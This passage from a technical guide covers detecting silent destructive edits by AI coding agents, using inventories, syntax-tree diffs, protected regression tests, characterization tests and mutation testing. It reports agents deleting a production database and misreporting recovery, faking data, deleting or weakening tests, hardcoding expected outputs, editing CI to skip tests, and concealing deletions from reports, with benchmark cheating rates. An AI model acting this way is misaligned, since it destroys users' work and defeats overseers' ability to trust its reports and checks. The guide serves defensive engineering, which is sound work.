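2. Run `git fsck`, which reports missing or damaged parts of the history.
3. Build the program and run its tests.
4. Load the database export into an empty database and compare the number of rows in each table.

The team should time the whole exercise, since an agent may make many more changes during a restore that takes a day.

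A successful test also shows that recovery is possible. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's production database, which held the application's live data. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that the agent then falsely told the user that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Someone who had already restored the database once would have had no reason to believe that claim.

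### Logging who ran each command

If something disappears, the team needs to know what deleted it, and the agent is not always responsible. In March 2026, a user reported in issue 40710 on Claude Code's public bug tracker that the agent was repeatedly running `git reset --hard` and destroying uncommitted work. The user later withdrew the claim. The cause was a tool of their own, running on the same machine for testing. Its settings pointed at the working folder, so each time it checked for updates, it reset that folder to match the remote version.

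The reporter had checked every tenth of a second for running Git commands and found none, but a Git command can start and finish between checks. A more reliable method is to put a small program called `git` in front of the real one to record each call before passing it on. This still misses programs that call the real Git directly or change files without it. The operating system's audit log has fewer gaps, because it can record every deletion and the process responsible. It also helps to run the agent under a separate user account, so that if the log shows another account deleted a file, the team can look elsewhere for the cause.

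The log should record the command that actually ran, which may differ from the one the agent meant to run. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user reports that a Codex agent tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently deleted the entire workspace. The command passed through two command-line programs before reaching the one that deletes folders, and the user thinks the folder's name was lost along the way. The deletion ran for about 14 seconds before hitting a time limit, far too long for a small folder. The agent's record would probably show only a request to delete a temporary folder.

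### Making the inventory

A snapshot lets a team recover lost work, but nobody will notice a loss by looking through thousands of files. The team therefore needs an inventory, a list that a program can make from the baseline and from each later version.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Files | Path, size and hash, and the destination of any link |
| Functions and classes | Name, inputs and the code inside |
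| Public interfaces | Every command, web address or function that outside users or programs rely on |
| Configuration keys | Name and value of each setting |
| Database tables | Columns, number of rows and hashes of records that should not change |

The file list should cover every place where the agent can write, not just the project folder. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project. The deletion spread across the whole drive, and the user noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared for some files in AppData, the folder where Windows programs keep a user's settings and data. A list of only the project's files would have missed most of the damage.

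The inventory should list public interfaces separately because the code often doesn't show who uses them. In the Makefile case, a list of available commands would have been enough to show the loss. For settings, the list must include values as well as names, because a value can change while the name stays the same. The inventory should also include tests, since an agent can delete or weaken those too.

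Row counts are a weak check on a database, because the count stays the same if an agent deletes 1,000 customers and invents 1,000 others. Hashes of old records, such as last year's completed orders, would reveal such a substitution. During the Replit incident, the user complained that the agent had been creating fake data to cover up bugs.

### What line counts and diffs hide

The inventory of functions requires a parser, a program that turns source code into a syntax tree. The tree represents each function, its statements and the parts of each statement. Python's own parser leaves out comments and spacing, so two versions of a function that differ only in layout have the same tree, even if a text diff marks every line as changed.

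The discount edit, which lost the expiry check, shows how much depends on the level of detail.

| What is compared | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| List of files | Nothing missing |
| Line count | Little change, or even growth, because of the new comments |
| Text diff | Well over a hundred lines removed and as many added |
| Names and inputs of functions | Nothing missing |
| Syntax tree of each function | `apply_discount` has changed |
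| Statements in each function | The expiry check has gone |

A function-level inventory misses the deletion because `apply_discount` is still there and still takes a price, a code and a date. Comparing the trees is much better, because it narrows a rewritten file down to the one function whose code is different. Comparing the statements identifies the loss itself. A short Python script can do this:

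```python
import ast

def statements(source):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    return {f.name: [ast.unparse(s) for s in f.body]
            for f in ast.walk(tree)
            if isinstance(f, ast.FunctionDef)}

old = statements(old_file)
new = statements(new_file)

for name, body in old.items():
    if name not in new:
        print("function gone:", name)
        continue
    for s in body:
        if s not in new[name]:
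            print("gone from", name + ":", s)
```

The variables `old_file` and `new_file` hold the text of the two versions. If the agent left the other functions' code unchanged, the script prints only this:

```text
gone from apply_discount: if today > code.expires:
    return price
```

A reviewer is unlikely to overlook two lines, but the script is only a sketch. It skips code outside functions, mixes up functions that share a name, and misses the removal of one of two identical statements. It also treats a long `if` block as a single statement, so it lists the whole block as removed when one line inside it changes. A production version would need to go through the tree level by level.

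Even a careful list of removals would miss edits that disable code without removing it. Suppose the agent had kept the expiry check but inserted a line above it that immediately returns the discounted price. Every old statement would still be present, but the check would never run. Only testing the function's behaviour would expose the fault.

The list can also become too long to read. If the agent renames `price` to `amount` throughout the function, both original statements appear on the list as removed. The comparison can avoid this by replacing variable names with neutral labels, but each variable needs its own label. If all variables shared one, the comparison would miss an edit that swapped two of them.

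For files without a suitable parser, a cruder method is to list every line of the old version that appears nowhere in the new one. In the discount example, the list would contain the expiry check and perhaps a few old comments. This method works on price lists and manuals as well as code, but it also lists lines the agent only reformatted, and it misses a deleted line if an identical one remains elsewhere in the file.

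### Moved, renamed or deleted

A function missing from its old place may have moved to another file or been renamed. The program searches the new version of the whole project for a function with the same syntax tree. If there is none, it looks for the closest match, since agents often alter code while moving it.

If a function of 30 statements loses one of them while moving to another file, it is still almost identical to the original, so a program that simply labels it "moved" will hide the loss. The program would miss the outage-causing change from "break" to "continue" for the same reason. It should therefore use similarity only to pair the old function with the new one, and then compare their statements as if the function had never moved.

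By default, Git treats a deleted file and a new one as a rename if they are at least 50% similar. A file can therefore lose a large part of its contents and still appear in the summary as renamed.

### Looking for remaining users

For each function that has actually been removed, the next step is to look for code that still calls it. A remaining call is strong evidence of a mistake, as with the deleted explainshell method in RepoClean.

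The search should cover the baseline as well as the new version. An agent that deletes a function often deletes the calls to it in the same change, so a search of the new version finds nothing. Searching the baseline shows which code used the function before the change, and the team can then ask whether each of those uses was meant to be removed.

Finding no calls to a function does not prove that it is unused. A program may build the function's name at runtime or read it from a settings file. A plain-text search of all files, including settings and documentation, catches some of these cases, but it cannot find users outside the repository, such as a customer's program or a colleague who types a command once a month. For public interfaces, a record of recent use is better evidence than a search of the code.

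A single statement has no callers, so the program has to look at the data the statement used. Suppose the expiry check was the only statement that read a discount code's `expires` field. After the edit, the shop still stores an expiry date for every discount code, but nothing reads it. A rule that reports any field or setting that was read before an edit but not after it would flag the discount edit without any discount-specific logic.

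### Comparing removals with the task

To find out which removals were mistakes, the team has to compare even a perfect list of them with what the user asked for, ideally recorded in a short note before the agent starts. For the discount task, the note would list one added field and no removals. Removing the expiry check is therefore out of scope, and the change must wait until a person approves the removal or the agent restores the line.

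Some requests are too vague for this. Another user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* asked Codex to clean up "generated/runtime junk" in a repository and lost a small folder outside the repository. The request left the agent to decide what counted as junk. It would have been safer for the agent to list the exact paths it wanted to delete, for the user to strike out any wrong ones, and for a separate program to then delete only the remaining paths.

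Refactoring is harder to check because it can legitimately replace hundreds of statements, so the list of removals can be long even when nothing is wrong. The team can ask the agent to move code in one commit and alter it in another. In the commit that only moves code, any statement without an exact counterpart is suspicious.

### Comparing the agent's account with the diff

Every removal that the agent's description does not mention needs an explanation, so the description should be checked against the list of removals as well as the diff. Looking in the diff for each thing the description mentions catches false claims but not omissions, and a silent destructive edit is usually left out of the description.

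False claims were more common than omissions in the 432 inconsistent descriptions that Gong and colleagues examined. In 45.4% of them, the main fault was a claim about a change that the agent had not made, and in 18.8% it was placeholder or generic text. For refactoring, however, the most common fault was leaving out significant changes, at 40.5%, and a missing line is also hardest to see in a refactoring diff.

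Gong and colleagues suggest that reviewers check whether the diff is empty, whether the description is too short for the amount of code changed, and whether it contains leftover template text. The length check might flag the discount edit, since its description is one sentence about a new field and its diff is hundreds of lines long, but the check would not identify what was missing.

An agent's report may omit something the agent never noticed, as in the discount example, or something it knew about. OpenAI found that its newest models made the second kind of omission more often in two tests mentioned in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), failing to report obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the problem. On most other alignment tests, the models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra,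 according to the summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A newer model's reports are therefore not necessarily more complete, even if its code is better.

A model can even delete something deliberately and leave the deletion out of its report. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models that they were research agents who had made a major discovery, and that their reports often leaked to the military. The discovery was sometimes dangerous, such as a method that would break much of today's encryption. GPT-5.6 deleted the result without reporting the deletion in 57% of the runs. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted it, and always said so when they did. The scenario gave the models a strong reason for secrecy that ordinary programming does not, so we can infer little from the figure about how often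 coding agents hide deletions.

The Replit incident is the best-known case of false reports from a coding agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor, spent about 100 hours building an application with Replit's agent and posted about it daily. On the eighth day, he wrote that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a test. He later posted what appeared to be screenshots of the agent admitting that it had deleted the production database without permission during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and promised to automatically separate development and production databases. The other details come from Lemkin's posts.

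The agent admitted the deletion but was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, so even a frank report needs checking. If an agent admits to damage, the team should immediately stop the work and compare the current state with the baseline, because its report may not cover all the damage. The comparison is also necessary when the report mentions no damage.

Asking the agent to explain each removal is useful, but the explanation may be wrong, as the word "deprecated" was in the Makefile case. An agent asked about the missing expiry check might reply that the check was redundant. The reviewer should accept that answer only if the user's request or the baseline supports it, for example because another function already rejects expired codes.

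## Running regression tests the agent cannot alter

A list of removals shows which code is gone, but not whether the remaining code still behaves as it did. To check that, the team runs the same tests on the baseline and on every later version, and treats any test that used to pass and now fails or is missing as a possible regression. The agent must not be able to edit those tests, because it could then change or delete the ones that would reveal a regression.

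### Comparing results test by test

1. Run the whole test suite on the baseline several times and save each test's result under its full name.
2. Copy the tests, and everything needed to run them, to a place where the agent cannot write.
3. After each change, put the agent's program code and the protected tests together in an empty folder and run them there.
4. Compare the results by name and list every test that passed on the baseline and now fails, skips or is absent.
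5. Hold the change until the agent repairs the code or a person retires the test.

The comparison takes only a few lines:

```python
for test, before in baseline.items():
    after = current.get(test, "absent")
    if before == "passed" and after != "passed":
        print(test, after)
```

The total number of passing tests can hide a broken test, as in RepoClean, and deleted tests. For example, if 240 tests pass on the baseline, and an agent with an unprotected suite breaks one, deletes two and adds six that pass, the total rises to 243.

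A test can disappear from the results even when the agent cannot delete it. If the agent renames a function that a test file imports, the file may fail to load, and the testing tool may report one error instead of a result for each test in the file. Skipped tests need checking too, because many tests skip themselves when a library or setting is missing, and CI services usually count a skip as success.

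Anyone can also use the saved baseline results to check whether the agent broke a test or the test was already failing. The agents in FeatureArc often said that a failing test had failed before they started, but they rarely checked.

After each accepted change, the team copies its new tests into the protected set. Pan and colleagues recommend running all earlier tasks' tests after every change, so that the agent can repair a failure while it is still local.

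### What to protect

The protected copy should include the test files, the data they load, the settings that decide which tests run, and the CI configuration file. In *AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'*, a developer describes asking an agent to translate a program called typia into another language and keep working until its tests passed. In one attempt, the agent deleted every failing test. In another, it wrote the expected outputs into a lookup table with 168 cases. In a third, it substituted a different library and edited the CI file to skip the tests that library failed. Protecting the test files would have prevented only the deletion. Protecting the CI file as well would have prevented the agent from skipping tests, but the lookup table would still have passed.

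Another developer's audit, *275 Tests, One Session, Zero Confidence*, found that an agent had weakened assertions, the statements in a test that compare actual with expected results. The agent had also lowered the project's minimum test coverage, which is a setting rather than a test.

Whether the agent should be able to read the tests is a harder question. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the task description, then told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and avoided most of that loss, but models could still write code that recognised a test's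 input and returned the expected answer.

A reasonable compromise is to give the agent a readable copy of the tests to run freely, and to keep a smaller hidden set with different inputs. If the readable test tries a 20% discount code on 1 July, the hidden one can try a 35% code on 3 August. A lookup table built from the readable test would fail the hidden one. However, *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives agents opportunities to cheat, found that hidden tests improved detection only minimally, while a model that judged the code did well in clear cases.

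### Retiring tests when behaviour should change

Some old tests should fail after a requested change. If the shop decides to accept discount codes for a week after they expire, a test that expects the full price on 1 July is wrong. A person retires that test by adding its name to a list, along with the request that made it obsolete and the test that replaces it. The comparison ignores only the tests on this list. It is best to write the entry before the agent starts, because people may later be tempted to retire a test just to get a finished change accepted.

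The agent needs a way to propose retiring a test, but it may not approve the proposal itself. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help if they found an error in the task, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

An intended change can also leave behind tests that still pass but no longer check anything useful. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such tests stale. In one example, the developers of jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, changed how it indents its output. One test kept passing because it stripped out the line breaks before comparing, so a developer rewrote it to compare the formatted text.

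Shang and colleagues asked seven combinations of agent and model to find the tests that needed attention after 314 real changes. For stale tests, the average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tests that were stale with the share of stale tests that were flagged, was only about 36%. The agents mostly reacted to failures, so whoever retires a test should also read the passing tests for the same function.

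### Rerunning unstable tests

Some tests occasionally fail on unchanged code because they depend on timing, a network or the order in which tests run. If each of 2,000 tests fails this way once in 1,000 runs, about 86% of full runs will contain at least one false failure. A team that held changes for every failure would soon stop taking failures seriously.

Teams usually rerun a failed test and accept the change if the rerun passes. This is dangerous when the agent has made reliable behaviour unreliable. Suppose an edit causes a test to fail half the time, and the team ignores any failure if one of three reruns passes. The edit will get through about 94% of the time. It is safer to run the test 20 times on the baseline and 20 times on the new version. Ten failures on the new version and none on the baseline indicate a regression, but two failures on each don't show whether the edit did any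 harm.

Rerunning tests does not help when they interfere with each other. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a suite in which about half the tests shared one user account. The setup for one test signed that user up for an extra show, which broke another test that expected exactly one attendee, even though the feature it covered still worked. That failure would recur on every full run. Running the failing test alone on a fresh database would expose the cause, and giving each test its own user would remove it.

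### Selecting tests with a dependency graph

A full test suite can take hours, so teams often run only the tests that a change could affect. To choose them, a program builds a dependency graph, a map of which parts of the code use which others, and traces it from the changed code to the tests that depend on it.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built such a tool for coding agents working in Python. Its graph contains files, functions, classes and tests. The connections record which function calls another, which file imports another, which class extends another and which test exercises which code. The tool partly infers the last kind from file names, so it links `test_discounts.py` to `discounts.py`. It then scores each test as 0.7 times a weight for the type of connection plus 0.3 times a confidence value:

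| Connection to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The agent receives the result as a text file listing each source file's related tests, with a 20-line instruction to fix the problem, look up those tests, run them and repair any failures.

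Alonso and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. They also tried telling the agent to write tests before code, a well-known programming method, without saying which existing tests to run.

| Set-up | Patches produced | Passing tests that broke | Patches that broke at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
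| Ordinary instructions | 86 | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 30.2% |
| Test-first instructions | 75 | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 33.3% |
| Test-first instructions and map | 74 | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 33.3% |

Two tasks account for most of the fall from 6.08% to 1.82%, and the share of patches that broke something did not fall. Those tasks produced 402 of the 562 failures under ordinary instructions. In one of them, the map cut the failures from 322 to 12, and in the other, the agent with the map produced no patch. Without those two tasks, the rates are 1.81% and 1.74%. Leaving them out understates the map's benefit, since preventing failures on that scale is valuable, but two tasks are too few to show that the map generally does so.

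The evidence that test-first instructions cause harm is almost as limited. Of the 799 failures, 683 came from four tasks in which every previously passing test broke. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions displaced useful code from the small model's limited context and encouraged more ambitious changes. They did not test larger models, which may not have this problem.

A graph built from source code, like a search for remaining callers, misses calls to functions whose names the program reads from a settings file. It also leaves out the settings files themselves, so changing a time limit in one would select no tests. Shang and colleagues found that even an exhaustive search of structural dependencies reached only 66% of the tests that developers had needed to update. Finding tests to update is a different task from finding tests that will fail, but the result gives some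 idea of how much such a search can miss. Selected tests give quick feedback while the agent works, but the team should still run the full suite before accepting a change.

### Why full coverage can miss a deletion

Protected tests can only catch the loss of behaviour that they exercise. Programmers usually estimate how much that is by measuring coverage:

- Line coverage is the share of executable lines that run at least once during the tests.
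- Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the program's decisions that occur during the tests. An `if` has two outcomes, true and false.
- Changed-line coverage is the share of executable lines added by a change that the tests run.

In the discount example, every test uses a valid code. The original function has these two lines:

```python
    if today > code.expires: return price
    return price * (1 - code.rate)
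```

Both lines run because the program evaluates the condition even when it is false. After the agent deletes the expiry check, the remaining line still runs.

| Measure for `apply_discount` | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Branch coverage | 50% | No branches left to miss |
| Changed-line coverage | Not applicable | 100% |

Deleting the untested branch makes the coverage report look better. Changed-line coverage counts only added lines, so it would have had nothing to measure if the agent had deleted the check without rewriting the file. The 50% coverage on the baseline is the useful figure. Before an agent edits a file, the team should list the file's untested branches and write tests for them.

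Tests can reach full branch coverage without checking any results. A test that calls the function with the date 1 July runs the expired branch, but it will miss a wrong price if it never checks the price. The mutation score measures how well the tests detect wrong results. It is the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests detect.

Existing tests often miss much of the code that agents write. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents. Of the 4,387 that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. To measure coverage, they rebuilt 1,877 merged requests and ran the projects' tests without the ones the agents had added. The existing tests ran 61.5% of the added lines in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python requests, the existing tests ran none of the added lines.

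These percentages don't measure the chance of catching a regression, because much of the added code was new, and a project cannot have tests for a feature that does not exist yet. The results for error handling are more worrying. Tests missed 81.0% of the lines added to error-handling blocks in Python and 86.0% in Java, though the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. The outage in which a model changed a "break" to a "continue" began in such a block.

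When agents changed both code and tests, their new tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9% of requests in Java and 22.5% in Python. Some of the Java changes already had full coverage. In Python, most of the requests without an increase did add tests, but those tests ran other code.

### How many faulty changes pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many faulty changes get past ordinary tests. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from 30 leading agents, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%.

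To create them, a model first wrote extra tests from the problem description and the developers' own fix, and loosened any that depended on the details of that fix. It then added tests for relevant lines that the tests had not yet run. Finally, it wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the original tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The first round of tests exposed at least one faulty patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding the tests for unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, while adding those based on deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

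One task involved a database password in Django, a framework for building websites. The developers' fix converted the password to text before handing it to another program. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches failed a stronger test that used a number as the password.

The tests' miss rate differs from the 19.8% because it also depends on how many faulty patches the original tests rejected. If every agent attempted all 500 tasks and every rejection was correct, the original tests missed about 36% of the faulty patches.

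Both figures depend on whether the stronger tests are fair. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests by hand, found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and corrected them. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the rejection rate to 15.2%.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, raise a more serious objection, that SWE-ABS may reject patches for lacking behaviour the problem description doesn't require. They examined 60 Django patches that SWE-ABS had rejected and reclassified eight as correct, mostly because the tests required details such as a particular function name or message. Claude Opus 5.5 then classified the behaviour missing from the other 52 as required by the problem description in 6 cases, not required in 32 and unclear in 14. SWE-ABS rejects about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. If the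 sample is typical, about 2% of the patches that pass those tests clearly break a stated requirement, or 6% with the unclear cases. These estimates are rough, and no person repeated the model's judgements.

The objection matters less for silent destructive edits. When adding a currency field, the agent still has to preserve the expiry check, even though the request doesn't mention expired codes. A test may check behaviour that the request doesn't mention, as long as the baseline already behaves that way. SWE-ABS derives its tests from the developers' fix, so some of them may require behaviour that the program never had. A team can avoid this problem by including a regression test only if it passes on the baseline.

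### How agents treat existing tests

In ordinary work, agents delete tests less often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of agent use, in 391 Java projects. The comparison was between pull requests of the same size within the same project, because the projects that use agents most also tend to test less. For every 100 pull requests, about 7 to 10 more added a test when agents were involved, 5 to 8 fewer modified one and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. When agents modified a test, they were slightly more likely than people to add an assertion.

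An agent can leave a test in place but remove all its assertions, so that the test fails only if the program crashes. Milanese and colleagues found that this happened to 0.79% of the tests modified in agents' pull requests and 0.49% of those modified in people's. The cases clustered in a few projects, and some may be harmless because the programmer had moved the assertions into a shared function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

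*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, describes agents that reasoned they should not disable tests and then quietly did so, though it does not report how often. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were explicitly told not to modify tests, but doing so made up more than 79% of their cheating on one set of tasks. Newer models seem to cheat less. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling them not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These figures cover all cheating, not just changes to tests.

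The two kinds of evidence are compatible because most tasks give an agent no reason to touch an old test, while the impossible tasks gave it a strong one. The study by Milanese and colleagues also includes only merged requests, so it leaves out any deletion that a reviewer noticed and rejected.

Tests need protection even if the average deletion rate is low, because an agent has the most reason to remove a test when it fails, which is also when the team most needs the result. In a typical project, 3.7% of the agents' requests that changed both code and tests deleted a test of code they had changed. Most such deletions are probably legitimate, but at that rate somebody has to judge about seven of every 200 such requests. With a protected copy of the tests, each deletion is treated as a proposal to retire the test, and the old test keeps running until a person decides.

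### Recording behaviour that has no tests

Protecting tests from the agent is of little use if they don't cover the important part of the program. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes a change to more than a hundred lines of an application built with Claude. The existing tests caught several breakages in peripheral features, but none of them covered posting, the application's central function.

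When no tests exist, a team can record what the baseline does now and use the results as the expected answers. Programmers call these characterization tests. The team picks inputs on both sides of every condition in the code, runs the baseline on them and saves the outputs. For the discount function, that means dates before, on and after the expiry date:

```python
expires = date(2026, 6, 30)
for today in (date(2026, 6, 1), expires, date(2026, 7, 1)):
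    for rate in (0, 0.2, 1, 1.5):
        code = DiscountCode(rate, expires)
        save(today, rate, apply_discount(100, code, today))
```

For a rate of 0.2, the recorded prices are 80, 80 and 100. After the agent's edit, the last price becomes 80, and the comparison reports the change. The rate of zero would not have revealed the loss, since the price is 100 with or without the expiry check, so it helps to record prices for several rates.

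An agent can help choose the inputs, but the expected outputs must come from running the baseline, not from the model's prediction of what the code should do. Because the team keeps the baseline, it can also add inputs later, such as real orders from last month, and run both versions on them. Before comparing the outputs, the team has to remove values that differ on every run, such as the current time, but it should remove as little as possible to avoid repeating the mistake of the jsoup test that stripped out the line breaks.

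This method's weakness is that it records bugs along with correct behaviour. A discount rate of 1.5 makes no sense, but the baseline accepts it and returns a price of −50, so the recording lists −50 as the expected answer. If an agent later makes the function reject such rates, the test fails, and an agent told to make every test pass may put the bug back.

The team should therefore label recorded tests as observed behaviour and keep them apart from tests of known requirements. A change that fails a requirement test is wrong unless the requirement has changed, but when a recorded test fails, somebody has to decide whether the recorded answer or the new one is right. A person who reads the recorded answers beforehand will catch obvious errors like a negative price, but probably not a tax that is wrong by one cent.

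Recording too much detail causes false alarms, as the over-specific tests in SWE-ABS did. It is better to record what users and other programs depend on, such as prices, stored data and the format of exported files, than internal function names or the exact wording of messages. The recording should also include bugs that other programs rely on. If another company's software uses a misspelled field name, correcting the spelling would break that software.

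## Using mutation testing to find what the tests would miss

Protected tests and recorded behaviour reveal a loss only if one of them runs the lost code and checks the result. A team can find the gaps in advance with mutation testing. They make copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and see whether any test fails on each copy. If every test passes on a copy without the expiry check, the same tests will pass when an agent drops the check by accident.

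### Making and scoring mutants

1. Run the tests on the baseline and confirm that they all pass.
2. Make the mutants. A tool applies fixed rules, or mutation operators, to the code, making one change per mutant. One operator might replace a plus with a minus, and another might delete a statement. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) names two such tools for Python, mutmut and cosmic-ray.
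3. Run the tests on each mutant.
4. Sort the mutants into killed, surviving, uncovered and equivalent.
5. Calculate the mutation score.
6. For each surviving or uncovered mutant that matters, write a test that passes on the baseline and fails on the mutant.

| Class | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | At least one test failed | Nothing |
| Surviving | Tests ran the changed code, and all passed | Add a test that checks the result |
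| Uncovered | No test ran the changed code | Add a test that reaches it |
| Equivalent | The mutant behaves like the original on every input | Leave it out of the score |

```text
mutation score = killed / (all mutants - equivalent mutants)
```

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants. The tests kill 60, 20 survive, 10 are uncovered and 10 are equivalent. Excluding the equivalent mutants, the score is 60/90, or 67%, so the tests miss 33% of these planted faults.

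Equivalent mutants behave the same as the original code, so they survive testing and look like gaps in the tests. For example, changing `len(codes) == 0` to `len(codes) <= 0` has no effect, since a list cannot have a negative length. No tool can recognise every such case, so someone has to examine the surviving mutants. Without this check, the mutation score may be too low.

### Mutants that delete code

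Many mutation operators imitate typos, such as `>=` for `>`. A silent destructive edit often leaves something out, so mutants that delete a statement or empty a whole function resemble it most closely.

Mutation testing can delete a single statement, which reproduces an agent dropping a line while rewriting a file. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that creates an empty buffer, copies data into it and returns it. The tests run every line but never check the buffer's contents, so they still pass if the line that copies the data is deleted.

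Mutation testing can also imitate a larger loss by emptying whole functions. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) describes a tool that removes a function's body, or replaces it with a fixed return value if the function must return something. The tool tries two different values, because a test might happen to expect one of them. If no test fails on either version, the function is "pseudo-tested", meaning that tests run it but would still pass if it did nothing. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites an analysis of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of pseudo-tested functions was 10.1%. In a project with that share, an agent could empty about one function in ten without causing a test to fail.

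Emptying a function is a drastic change, so this method needs few mutants and produces few equivalent ones. *Descartes* (2018) presents a tool that does it for Java. But a function can lose its most important condition and keep most of its other code, so a team also needs mutants with smaller changes for code that matters.

### Four mutants of the discount function

The discount function shows the difference. Its original tests only use codes well before their expiry date, like the 1 June test below. The table gives the price each mutant returns for an item costing 100 with a 20% code that expires on 30 June.

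| Version | 1 June | 1 July | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Expiry check deleted | 80 | 80 (wrong) | 80 |
| `>` changed to `>=` | 80 | 100 | 100 (wrong) |
| `-` changed to `+` | 120 (wrong) | 100 | 120 (wrong) |
| Body replaced by `return price` | 100 (wrong) | 100 | 100 (wrong) |

The original tests kill the last two of the four mutants, for a score of 50%. They would fail if the function stopped giving discounts, but would still pass if it gave everyone a discount.

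Adding a test for 1 July, when the code has expired, kills the mutant without the expiry check and raises the score to 75%. The `>=` mutant still survives because both comparisons treat the code as expired on that date. They give different results only on the expiry date itself, 30 June, so a test for that day that expects 80 kills the last mutant and brings the score to 100%.

A real tool would make more than four mutants. For example, it might make the expired branch return nothing instead of the full price. None of the original tests reach that branch, so this mutant would start out uncovered, and the test for 1 July would kill it.

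If the team first ran this exercise after the agent's edit, it would find nothing wrong. The edit removed the expiry check, so a tool can no longer make the two mutants that alter or delete that check. The original tests kill the other two mutants, so the damaged function scores 100%. A team therefore has to mutate the baseline before the agent edits the code.

### How well mutants stand in for real bugs

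Planted faults are useful only if the tests that catch them also catch real ones. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, checked this on 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed. For each bug, they mutated the lines affected by the fix in every way their tool allowed, producing almost 400,000 mutants in total. They looked for mutants that the tests from before the fix missed but the tests submitted with it caught. A developer who had seen such a mutant earlier and written a test for it would have had a good chance of catching the bug.

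About 70% of the bugs (1,043) had at least one such mutant. The existing tests already ran the faulty code, so a coverage report would not have helped. Most of these mutants came from deleting statements, partly because that operator produces the most mutants. The 70% figure somewhat overstates what Google's everyday system would catch, because that system makes only one mutant per line and shows developers a small selection.

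The researchers examined 50 of the 459 other bugs by hand. In 14 cases, the tool had a suitable operator but it was too weak. For example, the deletion operator skipped `return`, `break` and `continue` because removing them often stops the program from compiling or makes it loop forever. The tool would probably not have made a mutant resembling the edit that began the outage, in which a model changed a `break` to a `continue`. In another 13 cases, the tool lacked an operator that could have helped, such as one that swaps variable names. Adding that operator can quadruple the number of mutants.

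In the remaining 23 cases, no obvious operator could have produced a similar fault. These bugs included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in protocol design. Mutation testing can show whether the tests would fail if a rule in the code were damaged, but it cannot show that a rule was wrong or missing from the start. It is also little help with price lists and settings files, where the inventory of values from the baseline is a better check.

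A high mutation score is weaker evidence than a list of surviving mutants. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, cites earlier research that found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults among test suites of the same size. In one example of how this can happen, Leith describes a test that killed more than half of its mutants, an unremarkable rate, but checked only the uppercase branch of a function with separate branches for uppercase and lowercase text. Of the 37 mutants, 35 changed the surrounding code and one changed each branch. The surviving mutant in the lowercase branch revealed the defect, but the score did not.

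### Keeping the number of mutants manageable

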